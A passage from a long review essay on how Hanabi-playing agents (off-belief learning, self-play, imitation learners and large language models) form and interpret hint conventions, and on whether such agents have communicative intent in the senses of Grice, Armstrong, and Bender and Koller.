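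In a broader experiment, Fukushima and Puphal stopped both players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it, which lowered the average score from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents got around the block by making many of the blocked plays one turn later. The share of plays on cards hinted earlier rose from 34% to 66%, and the gap in that situation rose from +6.4 to +17.5. The hint still meant "play this card", but the partner acted on it later. When the researchers also banned the later plays, so that the agents could never play a card they knew only from colour hints, the score fell by 5.77 points and the total gap shrank to +3.5.

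The results for the eight finer categories were similar. Blocking them one at a time lowered the score by amounts that add up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. When only one category is blocked, the same information can usually lead to a different play, but fewer alternatives remain when all eight are blocked.

A category's contribution to the gap is therefore a poor guide to how much the team needs it. Losing a convention would also do less lasting harm than the experiments suggest, because the agents had no chance to retrain and develop a replacement. The experiments do add causal evidence that level 5's score depends on plays that the hints' literal content doesn't justify. Lowe and colleagues recommend testing for listening by changing the message and observing the response, but in these experiments the message stayed the same and the software removed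 the response.

### Hints about a different card

People and level 5 have almost identical gaps on immediate plays after a colour hint. Fukushima and Puphal also compared them across 21 finer situations, and in the more common ones people were about as close to level 2 as to level 5. People resemble these levels partly because the researchers excluded from this comparison the 11 situations in which people's gap was larger than every OBL level's. People also use conventions earlier, with a gap of +18.3 in the first five turns of a game, compared with +6.8 for level 5.

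The largest differences are in indirect reference.

| The partner has just hinted at a different card | People: share of plays | People: gap | Level 5: share of plays | Level 5: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By colour | 2.64% | +61.3 | 0.28% | +13.7 |
| By number | 1.33% | +41.1 | 0.19% | +10.3 |

Many of the human plays resemble a finesse, in which a hint about a card that can't be played yet prompts a player to play the card that must come before it. In a two-player game, both cards have to be in the same hand. Suppose the red stack is at 1, Bob knows that one of his cards is a 3, and Alice tells him that this card is red. The red 3 can't be played yet, so Bob can infer that Alice also wants him to play a red 2, and by convention he assumes it is his newest unmarked card. People played an unmarked card right after a colour hint about another card 193 times. By the literal count, 69.6% of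 these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did.

The researchers found the same pattern in the 1,858 public games from Dizdarević and colleagues' challenge, with gaps of +48.9 after colour hints and +39.9 after number hints. None of these games appear in the first collection, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. However, the second collection contains no games that ended on a third failed play. It also comes from the same website and community, so it can't show whether people who haven't learned the finesse would play this way.

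Indirect reference is also rare. It accounts for about 2 of the 26 percentage points in people's total gap, calculated by multiplying each share of plays by its gap. The qualitative difference between people and level 5 is striking, but it accounts for less than half of the difference between their total gaps.

Fukushima and Puphal suggest that OBL may be unable to express such hints. Each level interprets past moves as if the level below had made them. If that level never hints at a red 3 to get a red 2 played, Bob learns nothing about his newest card from the hint, so he has no reason to play it and Alice gains nothing by giving the hint. The convention "red means play" can develop from the hints that literal players give, but a finesse cannot, because the hint is useless until both players treat it as a signal.

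This is the authors' interpretation, which they didn't test. Their results make it less likely that adding more levels would be enough, since level 5's gap on the finesse-like plays after colour hints is only +6.1, compared with +63.9 for people. The difficulty also seems specific to OBL rather than common to trained agents. The Bayesian Action Decoder's colour hints could signal that the partner's newest card was playable even when they didn't point to that card. But it learned this convention in ordinary self-play, which allows the arbitrary codes that OBL is designed to prevent.

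### What imitators lose

An agent that learns from human games might learn the finesse directly. To test this, Fukushima and Puphal trained one network to imitate people, using 1,700 of the public games, and another to imitate level 5, using about the same number of games. Neither network could play sensibly with a copy of itself, and the one trained on human games scored zero in all of those games. The researchers therefore measured each network's plays in 500 games with level 5 as its partner.

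The human imitator learned the common convention. When it played its newest card immediately after a colour hint about that card, its gap was +59.9, slightly above level 5's +56.8. When the colour hint was about a different card, its gap was −5.7, compared with +61.3 for people. When it played a newest card that no hint had ever pointed to, the play failed 95.5% of the time and the gap was −32.0, compared with +48.8 for people. It had learned that people sometimes play unmarked cards, but not the situations in which they do so.

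Fukushima and Puphal attribute the loss to rarity, because each kind of unmarked play makes up only about 1% of the public games. The choice of partner complicates this explanation, since level 5 hardly ever uses a hint to get a different card played, and even an expert human would have found few such hints to act on. The level 5 imitator had a gap of about +3 on unmarked newest cards with the same partner, which suggests that the partner doesn't explain all of the human imitator's failures there. But that comparison can't show how the human imitator would have responded to a real finesse.

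More data may also help. As the number of training games rose from 1,858 to 20,000, the correlation across situations between the level 5 imitator's gaps and level 5's own gaps rose from 0.84 to 0.97. The human proxies in Dizdarević and colleagues' challenge learned from far more human games and then improved through reinforcement learning, so they may have kept more of these conventions, but Fukushima and Puphal didn't measure those proxies.

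## Tests of large language models as Hanabi players

Unlike the imitators that Fukushima and Puphal trained on records of moves, a large language model such as OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek-R1 has learned mostly from text. It has learned ordinary language this way, and probably Hanabi too, since the rules, strategy guides and the H-Group's conventions are all on the web. In most of the tests described here, the model had not been trained by playing for a shared score. Software describes the table in words, lists the legal moves and prompts the model to choose one.

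A large language model could get its Hanabi conventions from human writing. Self-play agents have to discover that "red" can mean "play this card", and agents trained with off-belief learning (OBL) have to derive it, but a language model's training text may already include it. That text also contains many conversations in which people mean more than they say.

### How much deduction a model can do for itself

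Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies. Each model played the same ten shuffles at each team size. The researchers wrote three prompts that differ in how much of the deduction the software does:

| Prompt | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Watson | The table, plus the colours and numbers that hints have directly established |
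| Sherlock | The same, plus every colour and number each card could still be, advice on strategy and a request to calculate probabilities |
| Mycroft | The table, what hints have directly established about the model's own cards, and its own notes from its previous turn |

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, generally averaged more than 13 points even with Watson, while other models generally averaged less than 10. With Sherlock, the best reasoning models averaged about 15 to 18. xAI's Grok-3-mini led with 18.0 points in three-player games and 17.4 in four-player games.

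These are partial scores for models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. The best models at the time scored near the 25th percentile of 80,699 games that people had logged on the website BoardGameGeek.

Sherlock mostly helped the reasoning models but made nearly all the others worse. Some mistakes had nothing to do with reading a partner's intentions. In one game, a model played a green 5 when the green stack was at 2, explaining that this would add three points.

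Sherlock's lists of possible cards give only the literal content of hints. In the red-card example, they would help Bob reach the figure of 2/9, but not work out why Alice said "red".

This may be why the lists made little difference in a smaller experiment, in which five copies of Grok-3-mini played the same shuffle ten times with each of several prompts. Removing the lists from a prompt used in an earlier benchmark raised the average score from 14.5 to 15.4, and the Sherlock prompt averaged 16.1. Small differences on a single shuffle are weak evidence, but these don't suggest that a lack of literal deductions was limiting the model's play.

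Keeping track of the game was a bigger problem. Scores were lower with Mycroft than with Sherlock, by about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 3.7 for both Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. Ramesh and colleagues had o4-mini grade two models' notes from five games against the software's records, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok-3-mini's notes scored 0.46 and o4-mini's scored 0.25. A model that has lost track of which card a hint pointed to has little chance of working out what its partner meant.

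### Training language models on Hanabi

The same researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on games that larger models had played. One version learned to imitate o3 and Grok-3-mini, which raised its score by about 21%. It began to hint at 1s early and play them reliably, but it became overconfident and lost some of its larger games early.

A second version was trained with reinforcement learning on about 6,000 samples of o3's play, in which a language model had rated the possible moves. On deck shuffles it had not seen in training, its average score rose from about 4.8 to 12.3 with the Sherlock prompt and from about 1.7 to 8.3 with the Mycroft prompt, about three points behind o4-mini in both cases. The reward was based on the ratings of individual moves rather than the team's score, so the model had no opportunity to develop a private code with copies of itself.

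Ramesh and colleagues then tested this version on tasks other than Hanabi:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Group guessing game, first 200 games | 61.0% | 73.0% |
| Group guessing game, second 200 games | 60.5% | 71.5% |
| Questions about the order of events in very long texts | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| Following detailed instructions, average of ten attempts | 30.9% | 31.5% |
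| Competition mathematics, average of ten attempts | 48.7% | 50.0% |

The gain in the guessing game is too large to be explained by luck in the games, though it comes from a single trained model. It is weaker evidence that the model had learned to read intentions, because the guessing game has no hints to interpret. Ten agents each propose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents never see one another's proposals and learn only whether the total was too high or too low, so success depends on adjusting sensibly to what the group does. The improvement on long texts fits the practice the model got from Mycroft in following a game from turn to turn.

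*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Vaithilingam Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) describes R3D2, a text-based agent trained by ordinary self-play. R3D2 receives a short description of the table and chooses among moves written as phrases such as "reveal blue 2". A small language model, already trained on ordinary text, converts the description and each move into numbers. The rest of the network uses these numbers and a memory of earlier turns to estimate how many points each move will lead to.

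Most learned Hanabi agents receive their view of the game as a long string of 0s and 1s whose layout changes with the number of players, so an agent trained for two players can't play a five-player game. R3D2 instead receives a text description, in which an extra player only adds another hand. It can therefore train on games of all sizes at once and apply what it learns in one size to another.

Ramesh and colleagues give R3D2's average self-play score as at least 20 points with two to four players and about 18 with five, mostly higher than the scores of the best language models in their own test. Vaithilingam Sudhakar and colleagues also report that R3D2 cooperates with agents trained by quite different methods. R3D2 used text to represent the game flexibly but learned to play from the score, whereas a large language model can also draw on what people have written about Hanabi.

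### Knowing a convention and using it

The human proxies in Dizdarević and colleagues' challenge give some idea of how useful that written knowledge is. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 a text description of the current game state, without training it on Hanabi. In a second version, they added a description of the H-Group's conventions, which the proxies had learned from human games. Each result comes from 100 games under strict scoring.

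| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, no conventions described | 5.43 | 0 |
| Two players, conventions described | 9.91 | 0 |
| Three players, no conventions described | 14.38 | 18 |
| Three players, conventions described | 14.62 | 18 |

The description nearly doubled the two-player average, too large an increase to plausibly be luck. But the median score stayed at 0, so at least half of the games still ended on a third failed play. If the team averaged about 20 points in the games it survived, it survived roughly a quarter of its games without the description and half with it. OBL, which had never seen human conventions in writing or in play, averaged 21.04 with the same proxies.

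Giving the model the conventions was therefore not enough to make it play well by them. To act on "play your newest unmarked card", a player has to remember which cards hints have pointed to and how the other cards shifted when it last drew one. It also has to notice that the convention applies, decide whether an exception does, and work through the same steps from its partner's position before giving a hint. One mistake can lose a life. Ramesh and colleagues found that models of the same generation were bad at keeping track of such details. The prompt may also have made this harder, since some conventions depend on earlier moves that a description of the current state might leave out.

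The three-player results are harder to explain. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than every other method tested, but its lead over the next best, which scored 14.03, is too small to mean much after 100 games. The description of the conventions made almost no difference. Either the model already knew enough of them for three-player games or it couldn't use the extra ones, and the scores don't show which.

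### Teams of different models

Ramesh and colleagues tried one combination of different models, Grok-3-mini with o4-mini. With the Mycroft prompt, teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored in between. In five-player games, replacing a single o4-mini with Grok-3-mini added about 1.7 points.

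The two models' scores did not drop sharply like those of the self-play agents, which fell from about 24 to 2.5 when the agents changed partners. Perhaps the models had learned similar ways of hinting from similar text. They may also have relied so little on conventions that they had little to misunderstand, in which case the stronger model helped just by making fewer mistakes. One pair of models is too few to test these explanations, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

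*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested models in much smaller games, where it is easier to see why a team fails. One is the cat-and-dog game from the OBL paper. Alice can take a guaranteed 5 points by showing Bob the pet, or try for 10 by signaling with a light. The game doesn't specify whether "on" means cat or dog.

Many models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched it on for a cat, which worked well when its partner was a copy of itself, but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the same signal to mean a dog. In its written reasoning, each model presented its own reading as the natural one, though Gemini also wrote, before settling on a code, that there was no inherent reason to prefer one to the other.

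Some models turned the light on regardless of which pet they saw, so the signal carried no information. GPT-5.2 did this almost every time when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. It showed Bob the pet in about 5% of these trials, compared with about 75% previously.

More recent models did not reliably avoid the mistake. The researchers varied how much reasoning three of them did before acting, and recorded how often each one, as Alice, chose to show Bob the pet:

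| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe move far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose it almost every time. General ability evidently does not reliably predict whether a model will notice that it and its partner don't share a code.

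A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions solved the problem in this game. With it, all 16 pairings of four models scored exactly 5 in every trial. But the instruction lowered scores in a ten-round version, where partners have time to settle on a code. Without it, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points out of 100 and pairs of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. When given the instruction, both played safe in every round and scored 50. These results also show that models can develop a convention with a partner during play. An OBL agent would not do this, because it interprets past moves in a fixed way.

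Language models can also coordinate by using the names of actions and cards. In some trials, the researchers asked each model to write a program for both players instead of choosing moves one at a time. One of the games was Tiny Hanabi, a two-card game from the Bayesian Action Decoder paper in which the first player's action can reveal that player's card. The researchers altered it to have two equally good codes worth 10 points and a safe option worth 8. Programs by different models averaged 9.5 points when paired, because the models had independently matched action A to card 1 and action C to card 2. Methods that ignore names, such as Other-Play, would have to use the safe option.

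The same habit failed in the cat-and-dog game. Some programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", which matches "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which matches "cat" with "off". When programs written by different models played together, they averaged −0.5 points.

Models did better when signals were more naturally connected to their meanings. In one game, a player shows a card from their own hand to tell a partner which of the partner's cards is the target. The shown card may share a feature with the target, or the partner may have to work out the target from the card that the player *didn't* show. Models choosing their moves one at a time did about as well as people in this game and mostly used the same strategies.

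Hanabi lies between these games, since its hints have literal meanings but players can add arbitrary conventions. The researchers also tried a reduced version of Hanabi with three colours, three numbers and one life. Most failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. Often, the player receiving a hint assumed the "Good Touch Principle" and the player giving it did not. The paper describes this principle as the expectation that players will eventually play every card a hint points to. Both models could have read about the principle, but that didn't ensure that both would apply it in the same game. The instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions didn't raise scores in this version.

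### Can a model say why its partner gave a hint?

Language models can describe their reasoning in words, which other Hanabi agents can't. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, used this to measure how well 14 models understood each other's hints in five-player games between copies. Whenever one player gave a hint, the software collected three statements:

- the hinter's reason for giving it
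- the recipient's account of what the hinter intended
- the hinter's prediction of how the recipient would interpret it

After the game, another language model compared the statements. It gave the recipient a high score for reading intent if the first two matched closely, and the hinter a high score for predicting how the recipient would interpret the hint if the last two matched closely.

All 14 models scored higher for reading a partner's intent than for predicting a partner's interpretation. For example, if Alice says "red" because she wants Bob to play the card, and Bob writes that she wants him to play it, he gets a high score for reading her intent. If Alice had predicted that he would only remember the colour, she gets a low score for prediction.

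Models that scored higher on reading intent also tended to do better at the game (r = 0.76). Prediction scores correlated less strongly with game performance (r = 0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize a model's ability to read its partner's intent.

Their figures don't justify that advice. Each correlation rests on just 14 pairs of averages, and a standard test on the published averages finds no significant difference between the two coefficients (p of about 0.11). A more capable model is also likely to write better explanations and make better moves, so both correlations could arise even if explaining a hint did nothing to improve play. Some models depart widely from the pattern:

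| Model | Reading intent | Predicting interpretation | Game score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.7 | 69.8 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.6 | 54.5 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8 | 72.5 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.1 | 68.3 | 30.0 |

Llama-3.3-70B scored higher than Qwen3-30B on both measures of understanding but did much worse at the game. The best game score here, 30 out of 100, equals only 7.5 on Hanabi's usual 25-point scale.

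The automatic grader is another weakness. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be biased and that the quality of its grades depends on its ability to reason. It also compares only what the players write. A hinter may write a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice of hint, and a recipient that is a copy of the same model may find the same reason plausible. Their statements would then match even though the hint conveyed very little. A better test would compare the recipient's interpretation with its next action, or change the hint and check whether the interpretation and the action both changed.

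Ramesh and colleagues found that explicit speculation about intent can also make play worse. In one experiment, several copies of a model advised another copy, which chose the move. One adviser was asked to infer teammates' intentions from their past moves. With the Watson prompt, this adviser offered only generic remarks, which the deciding copy ignored. With the Sherlock prompt and some worked examples, it speculated more freely, and two-player results became erratic. One game reached 23 points, but a few others ended below 10. The researchers removed this adviser from their two-player teams.

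### Intent that a model represents but doesn't act on

A bad move doesn't prove that a model misunderstood a hint, since the model may have inferred the intent but not used it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, found a gap of this kind in ordinary chat rather than in Hanabi.

Kwon gave six open models messages from people sharing something they had made. Some people wanted recognition and others wanted criticism. Both kinds of message ended with the same words, such as "here it is: the birdhouse", and only an earlier sentence indicated what the person wanted. Kwon then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity just before the model replies.

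The probe identified the person's intent perfectly in all six models, even with wordings it hadn't seen in training. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. When the messages only hinted at the intent, for example by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio, the probe was right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the word-counting classifier.

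Three of the six models often failed to act on this information, giving feedback to 35% to 43% of the people who only wanted recognition. When Kwon adjusted these models' internal activity in a direction closely related to the one the probe had found, 85% to 98% of replies respected the person's wish. Random adjustments of the same size had less effect in the two models where Kwon tried them.

However, in two of the three models, the adjustment also suppressed most of the criticism that people had explicitly asked for. For a different pair of intentions, wanting sympathy or wanting a solution, random adjustments worked about as well as the one based on the probe. The evidence that models represent a person's intent is therefore stronger than the evidence about how that representation affects what the models do.

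The same gap could explain some failures in Hanabi. DeepSeek-R1 might infer that a hint is a request to play and still choose another move, or it might never make the inference. Its scores with the human proxies can't distinguish these possibilities, but a probe trained on a model's internal activity just after a hint could help.

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when a speaker in a conversation implies something and then takes it back, as a Hanabi player does with a fix clue. The strongest models matched people at recognising some kinds of implied meaning, but models struggled to beat chance on examples from real conversations. They were also worse than people at revising their beliefs when a speaker withdrew an implication. Models often picked the right implied meaning without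 seeing the remark or its context, so some of their correct answers may have come from general expectations about the world rather than from working out what the speaker meant.

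## Whether these agents have communicative intent, and what that implies about language

Whether any Hanabi agent has communicative intent depends partly on how much the term requires. Three standards are in use:

- **Effect.** The agent chooses a signal because of what it predicts a partner will believe or do as a result.
- **Recognition.** The agent also means the signal to work through the partner's recognition of that aim, which is Grice's fuller condition.
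- **Mind.** The aim is a mental state, which the agent has in the way that a person has an intention.

A person who says "red" to get a card played normally meets all three conditions, but a simpler agent may not. For example, an animal could have a mind and call out to change what others do, without thinking about whether they recognise why it is calling.

### Communication without Gricean intentions

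Armstrong (2021), in *Communication before communicative intentions*, argues that many animals communicate in this way. His main example is the vervet monkey, which has different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Vervets look up and take cover in a bush when they hear an eagle call, and climb a tree when they hear a leopard call. Neither calling nor responding is automatic. A vervet that sees a predator calls only if it takes other vervets to be within earshot, and listeners barely look up if the caller's earlier eagle calls were unreliable.

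Armstrong distinguishes "minded communication" from the chemical signalling of bacteria by asking whether the messages can misrepresent the world, and whether the animals' expectations and preferences control how they send and respond to them. Vervet monkeys pass both tests. But nobody has found compelling evidence that they can think about what another vervet thinks, as Grice's conditions require.

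Armstrong also argues from evolution that communication came first and that Gricean intentions later made it more efficient and reliable. Biologists have suggested that our ancestors became able to think about each other's thoughts because it helped them hunt together, detect cheats or teach. All these explanations start with animals that already communicate, and it makes little sense to say that an ability evolved by improving something the animals couldn't yet do. Armstrong doesn't claim that the reverse order is impossible, and he allows that human language may need Gricean intentions.

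His alternative adapts Lewis's signalling game. The sender has a policy that turns its mental representations into signals, and the receiver has one that turns signals back into mental representations. Communication succeeds when three conditions hold:

- The two animals use this pair of policies although they could have used others.
- Both policies tie a signal to the same thing in the world.
- Neither animal would gain by changing its policy alone.

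Adult humans seem to consider whether a signal was intentional. *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* (Bohn and Frank, 2025) reports six online experiments with 231 American adults. A cartoon animal stands between two tables, one with two unfamiliar toys, A and B, and the other with only another A. The animal turns to the table with both toys and asks for "the dax", a made-up word. If it wanted A, it could have turned to the other table, so it probably wants B.

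People chose B about 80% of the time, and it made no reliable difference whether the animal spoke, pointed or only looked. But they drew the inference only when the animal knew about the other A. The preference for B disappeared when a barrier hid the other table from the animal (51%) or when the other A appeared only after the request (45%).

The last three experiments gave the animal another reason to turn towards the two toys:

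| Why the animal turned | Chose B | Chose B when the animal turned by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Another animal said "hi" | 64% | 75% |
| A bell rang | 59% | 74% |
| A tornado spun it round | 53% | 80% |

Only the difference in the tornado experiment was statistically reliable, and each experiment had just 30 participants. Still, the results fit the idea that people interpret a movement less as a message when they think it is less intentional.

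The inference resembles Bob's in the red-card example, where he considers what else Alice could have done with her token. It also suggests a test for recognition. A partner who relies on Alice's aim should stop drawing the inference if they learn that she gave the hint by accident.

### Five cases

The conclusions below are inferences from how the agents work, not results their designers reported, and a reader who defines communicative intent differently could reasonably dispute them.

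| Agent | Effect | Recognition | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program using the hat-guessing code | No | No | No |
| Intentional | Yes | No | No |
| Self-play agent | Clearly if it searches, otherwise loosely | No | Probably not |
| High-level agent trained with off-belief learning (OBL) | Loosely | In part | Probably not |
| Large language model | Sometimes | Not shown | Disputed |

The hat-guessing program calculates its hint from a fixed formula. It never predicts what a partner will do or compares hints by their results. The code's designers made that prediction for it. Human players who agreed to use the same code could meet all three standards, because each would give a hint in order to guide the others and would expect them to know this. So the code alone doesn't determine whether a player has communicative intent.

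Eger and colleagues' Intentional agent meets the effect standard most clearly, because it picks hints by the reactions it predicts. It fails the recognition standard because its tables cover what Bob knows about his cards but not what he thinks about Alice. If Bob reflexively played every card Alice pointed to, she would choose her hints in the same way. The project's web page, *Intentional AI for Hanabi*, explains that human players assume their partners are pursuing goals. That assumption guided the designers, but the agent does not represent it.

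The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a self-play agent, estimates how many points each legal move will lead to and picks the move with the highest estimate. A hint's value depends on what Bob does next, so the estimate includes his response, but the network doesn't have to predict that response separately. SAD therefore meets the effect standard only loosely. With SPARTA's search added, Alice simulates Bob's moves after each possible hint, so the agent meets the standard much more clearly.

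Bob's side of a self-play team fits Grice's account less well. He has learned which cards tend to go with which of Alice's moves, and he would do just as well if those moves had no purpose. During SAD's training, he learns to disregard Alice's exploratory moves, but only because the software shows him the move she preferred. After training, he gets no signal of whether a hint was accidental.

Suppose Alice and Bob are high-level OBL agents, both at level 3. Alice says "red" because Bob will then probably play the card. He plays it because he interprets the hint as if a level 2 player had given it, and such a player says "red" mainly about cards it wants played. Alice's hint therefore depends on Bob's inference about what a purposeful player would do, which is close to Grice's condition.

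This is different, though, because Bob attributes the hint to a level 2 player, and Alice isn't one. His belief network also doesn't need to represent anyone's aims, since it only has to learn which cards accompany which moves. The designers built the layers of reasoning into the training procedure, and the finished network may contain only the results of that reasoning.

Some language models write, before giving a hint, that they are giving it so that their partner will play a card. This would meet the effect standard if the written reason caused the model to choose that hint. Matching statements from two copies of a model can't establish that it did. A model can also describe Grice's conditions and write that it satisfies them. To show that it does, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its partner's understanding and check whether its hints change.

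By the mind standard, two copies of a self-play agent come close to meeting Armstrong's three conditions. They use one of many possible codes, they associate each hint with the same fact, and neither would gain much by changing its code alone. The SAD agents that misread each other's colour hints failed because they associated the same hint with different things.

But Armstrong's account applies only to agents with mental representations, which he thinks require senses that can track an object as its appearance changes and combine several cues into one view of a scene. A Hanabi program instead receives an exact list of the visible cards. Armstrong also requires flexible control by both sender and listener. The agents are flexible as senders, since they hold back a hint when another move looks better. As listeners, they can be much less flexible than vervets. The level 5 OBL agent, for example,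 kept treating a level 1 partner's colour hints as requests to play.

### Bender and Koller's argument about form

The best-known argument that language models lack meaning also depends on communicative intent. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or the movements of a speaker's mouth. They define meaning as a relation M between expressions and intents:

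M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), each linking an expression with an intent that someone can use it to evoke. Understanding *e* means working out *i*. To do this, a listener uses the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses, together with knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind.

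Text contains only expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on text alone, however much it gets, lacks the evidence to learn either M, the relation between expressions and communicative intents, or the expressions' conventional meanings.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and takes B's place. It can manage small talk, and when A describes her new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" with the things they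 refer to. Its earlier replies seemed meaningful because A interpreted them using her own knowledge of what the words meant.

The same reasoning applies to computer code. Bender and Koller imagine a model that has seen every well-formed Java program on GitHub, but never what any of them does when it runs. They think it would be absurd to expect this model to execute a program correctly.

The argument has held up poorly as a prediction about behaviour. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice and can often work out what a short program will do. But they aren't a clean test of a claim about form alone, because their training usually goes beyond predicting text.

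Bender and Koller anticipated this. They don't apply the argument to systems that learn from photographs, from records of whether a conversation succeeded, or from data labeled with how texts are related. They even accept that a suitably equipped learner could get some of the meaning of Java from the code on GitHub, because it includes tests that pair inputs with outputs.

### The argument from Hanabi

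Self-play agents learn from something other than form, and their training is simple enough to set out in steps:

1. The agent starts by moving more or less at random, and learns from neither human text nor human games.
2. Its reward is the team's score, and it needs information that only its partner can see.
3. Training favours hints that lead the partner to score. Over time, the hints convey more than their literal content, and partners act on the extra information.
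4. The agent then gives a hint because of the response it is likely to produce, since the hint gets its value from that response.
5. An agent can therefore acquire communicative intent, by the effect standard, without learning from text.
6. Bender and Koller's argument is thus about what a system learns from. It doesn't show that machines as such can't connect signals with intents.

Bender and Koller make the last point themselves when they limit their argument to training on form. Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a challenge because they thought it emphasized reasoning about other agents' beliefs and intentions. Bouchacourt and Baroni come closest to the fifth step in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*. They studied agents that develop signals while learning what objects are good for, and concluded that the agents solved their shared task through "genuine bilateral, referential communication".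 None of these researchers combines these points into an argument about intent in Hanabi.

The evidence for the third step is good, since the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) sometimes uses the hint "red" to get its partner to play a card that the hint doesn't point to. The fourth step is the most open to doubt.

### Objections and replies

Reward may have given a network useful signalling habits without giving it any communicative intent. Similarly, evolution favoured the poison dart frog's bright skin because it warns predators away, but the frog doesn't intend anything by its colours.

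Unlike the frog, which displays the same colours whoever is looking, a Hanabi agent chooses a hint to suit the cards and what its partner has already learned, and it often saves a hint token for later. How it acquired this ability doesn't settle whether it has communicative intent, since human speech is also a product of evolution and learning.

This reply works best for agents that make predictions during the game. SPARTA does so explicitly, and SAD at least compares estimated values. ACHA also learned from value estimates, but during play it picks moves from learned probabilities, so it is fair to call its hints trained reactions.

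Researchers could separate these cases by changing how Bob responds to "red", giving Alice a description of his new policy, and testing whether she stops using the hint without further training. An agent that searches could take the new policy into account immediately, while a network that has no way to use the description would keep giving the hint.

The rules of Hanabi supply the literal meaning of each hint, so the agents don't have to invent the word "red" or establish that it refers to a colour. They learn to use a language that the game's designer has already given them, and the software prevents them from giving false hints.

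The objection is right about the literal content of hints, but the argument depends on the meaning agents add to it, such as the extra meaning BAD's agents give to "red". Children also learn words that other people have already given a meaning.

The objection is stronger against OBL, whose conventions are designed to develop from the literal content. For those agents, the Hanabi argument shows only how intent can arise in the use of an existing language. Signalling games without any initial meanings are better evidence of how a language could start.

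**A private code is not a language.** Separately trained SAD agents could barely play together, so they had nothing like a common language. In a milder version of this problem, Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents communicated successfully but developed several idiolects, or personal ways of speaking, instead of a single language.

This is a good reason not to say that the agents have a language, but two people who share a secret code still communicate. OBL also shows that separately trained agents can end up with nearly the same conventions. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* reports that many Hanabi players found OBL agents more intuitive to play with than earlier agents, though this is the developer's own account.

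Even a shared Hanabi code lacks much of what makes a language useful. A two-player game has ten hints, one for each colour and number, and players cannot combine them into sentences or use them to discuss an earlier game. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, argues that human communication also depends on momentary conventions, which people continually create and renegotiate without discussing them.

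Most trained Hanabi agents don't communicate in the way Chater describes. *A Cooperative Benchmark* (Bellemare, 2019) describes an agent that played 20 billion moves in training, or about 166 million hours at a casual human pace. It formed its conventions during training and doesn't revise them to suit a new partner. Some pairs of language models came closer to Chater's description, settling on a code within ten rounds of a much simpler game.

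**Hanabi is fully cooperative, unlike conversation.** Its players share a score, while people in conversation can have competing interests, and they flatter, bargain and lie. Hu and Foerster note that communication is usually futile in games where one player's gain is another's loss.

Hasida's partial answer is that a liar and a suspicious hearer both have an interest in the message being understood, even if they disagree about whether the hearer should believe it. The lie can't work unless the hearer understands it, and its content may reveal to the hearer what the liar is up to.

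Cooperative games are a reasonable model of how people understand one another, but not of trust. Bob never has to ask whether Alice wants him to lose, so his training gives him no reason to learn to doubt her. An agent trained only on Hanabi would probably be very easy to deceive.

### What theories about chatbots imply for Hanabi

Philosophers have developed their views of machine intent mainly with chatbots in mind. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, show how the main positions are related by setting out three claims that can't all be true:

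- What chatbots produce is meaningful.
- An utterance is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that a speaker's intentions determine which linguistic conventions apply on a given occasion, so without intentions, nothing determines how to interpret the words.

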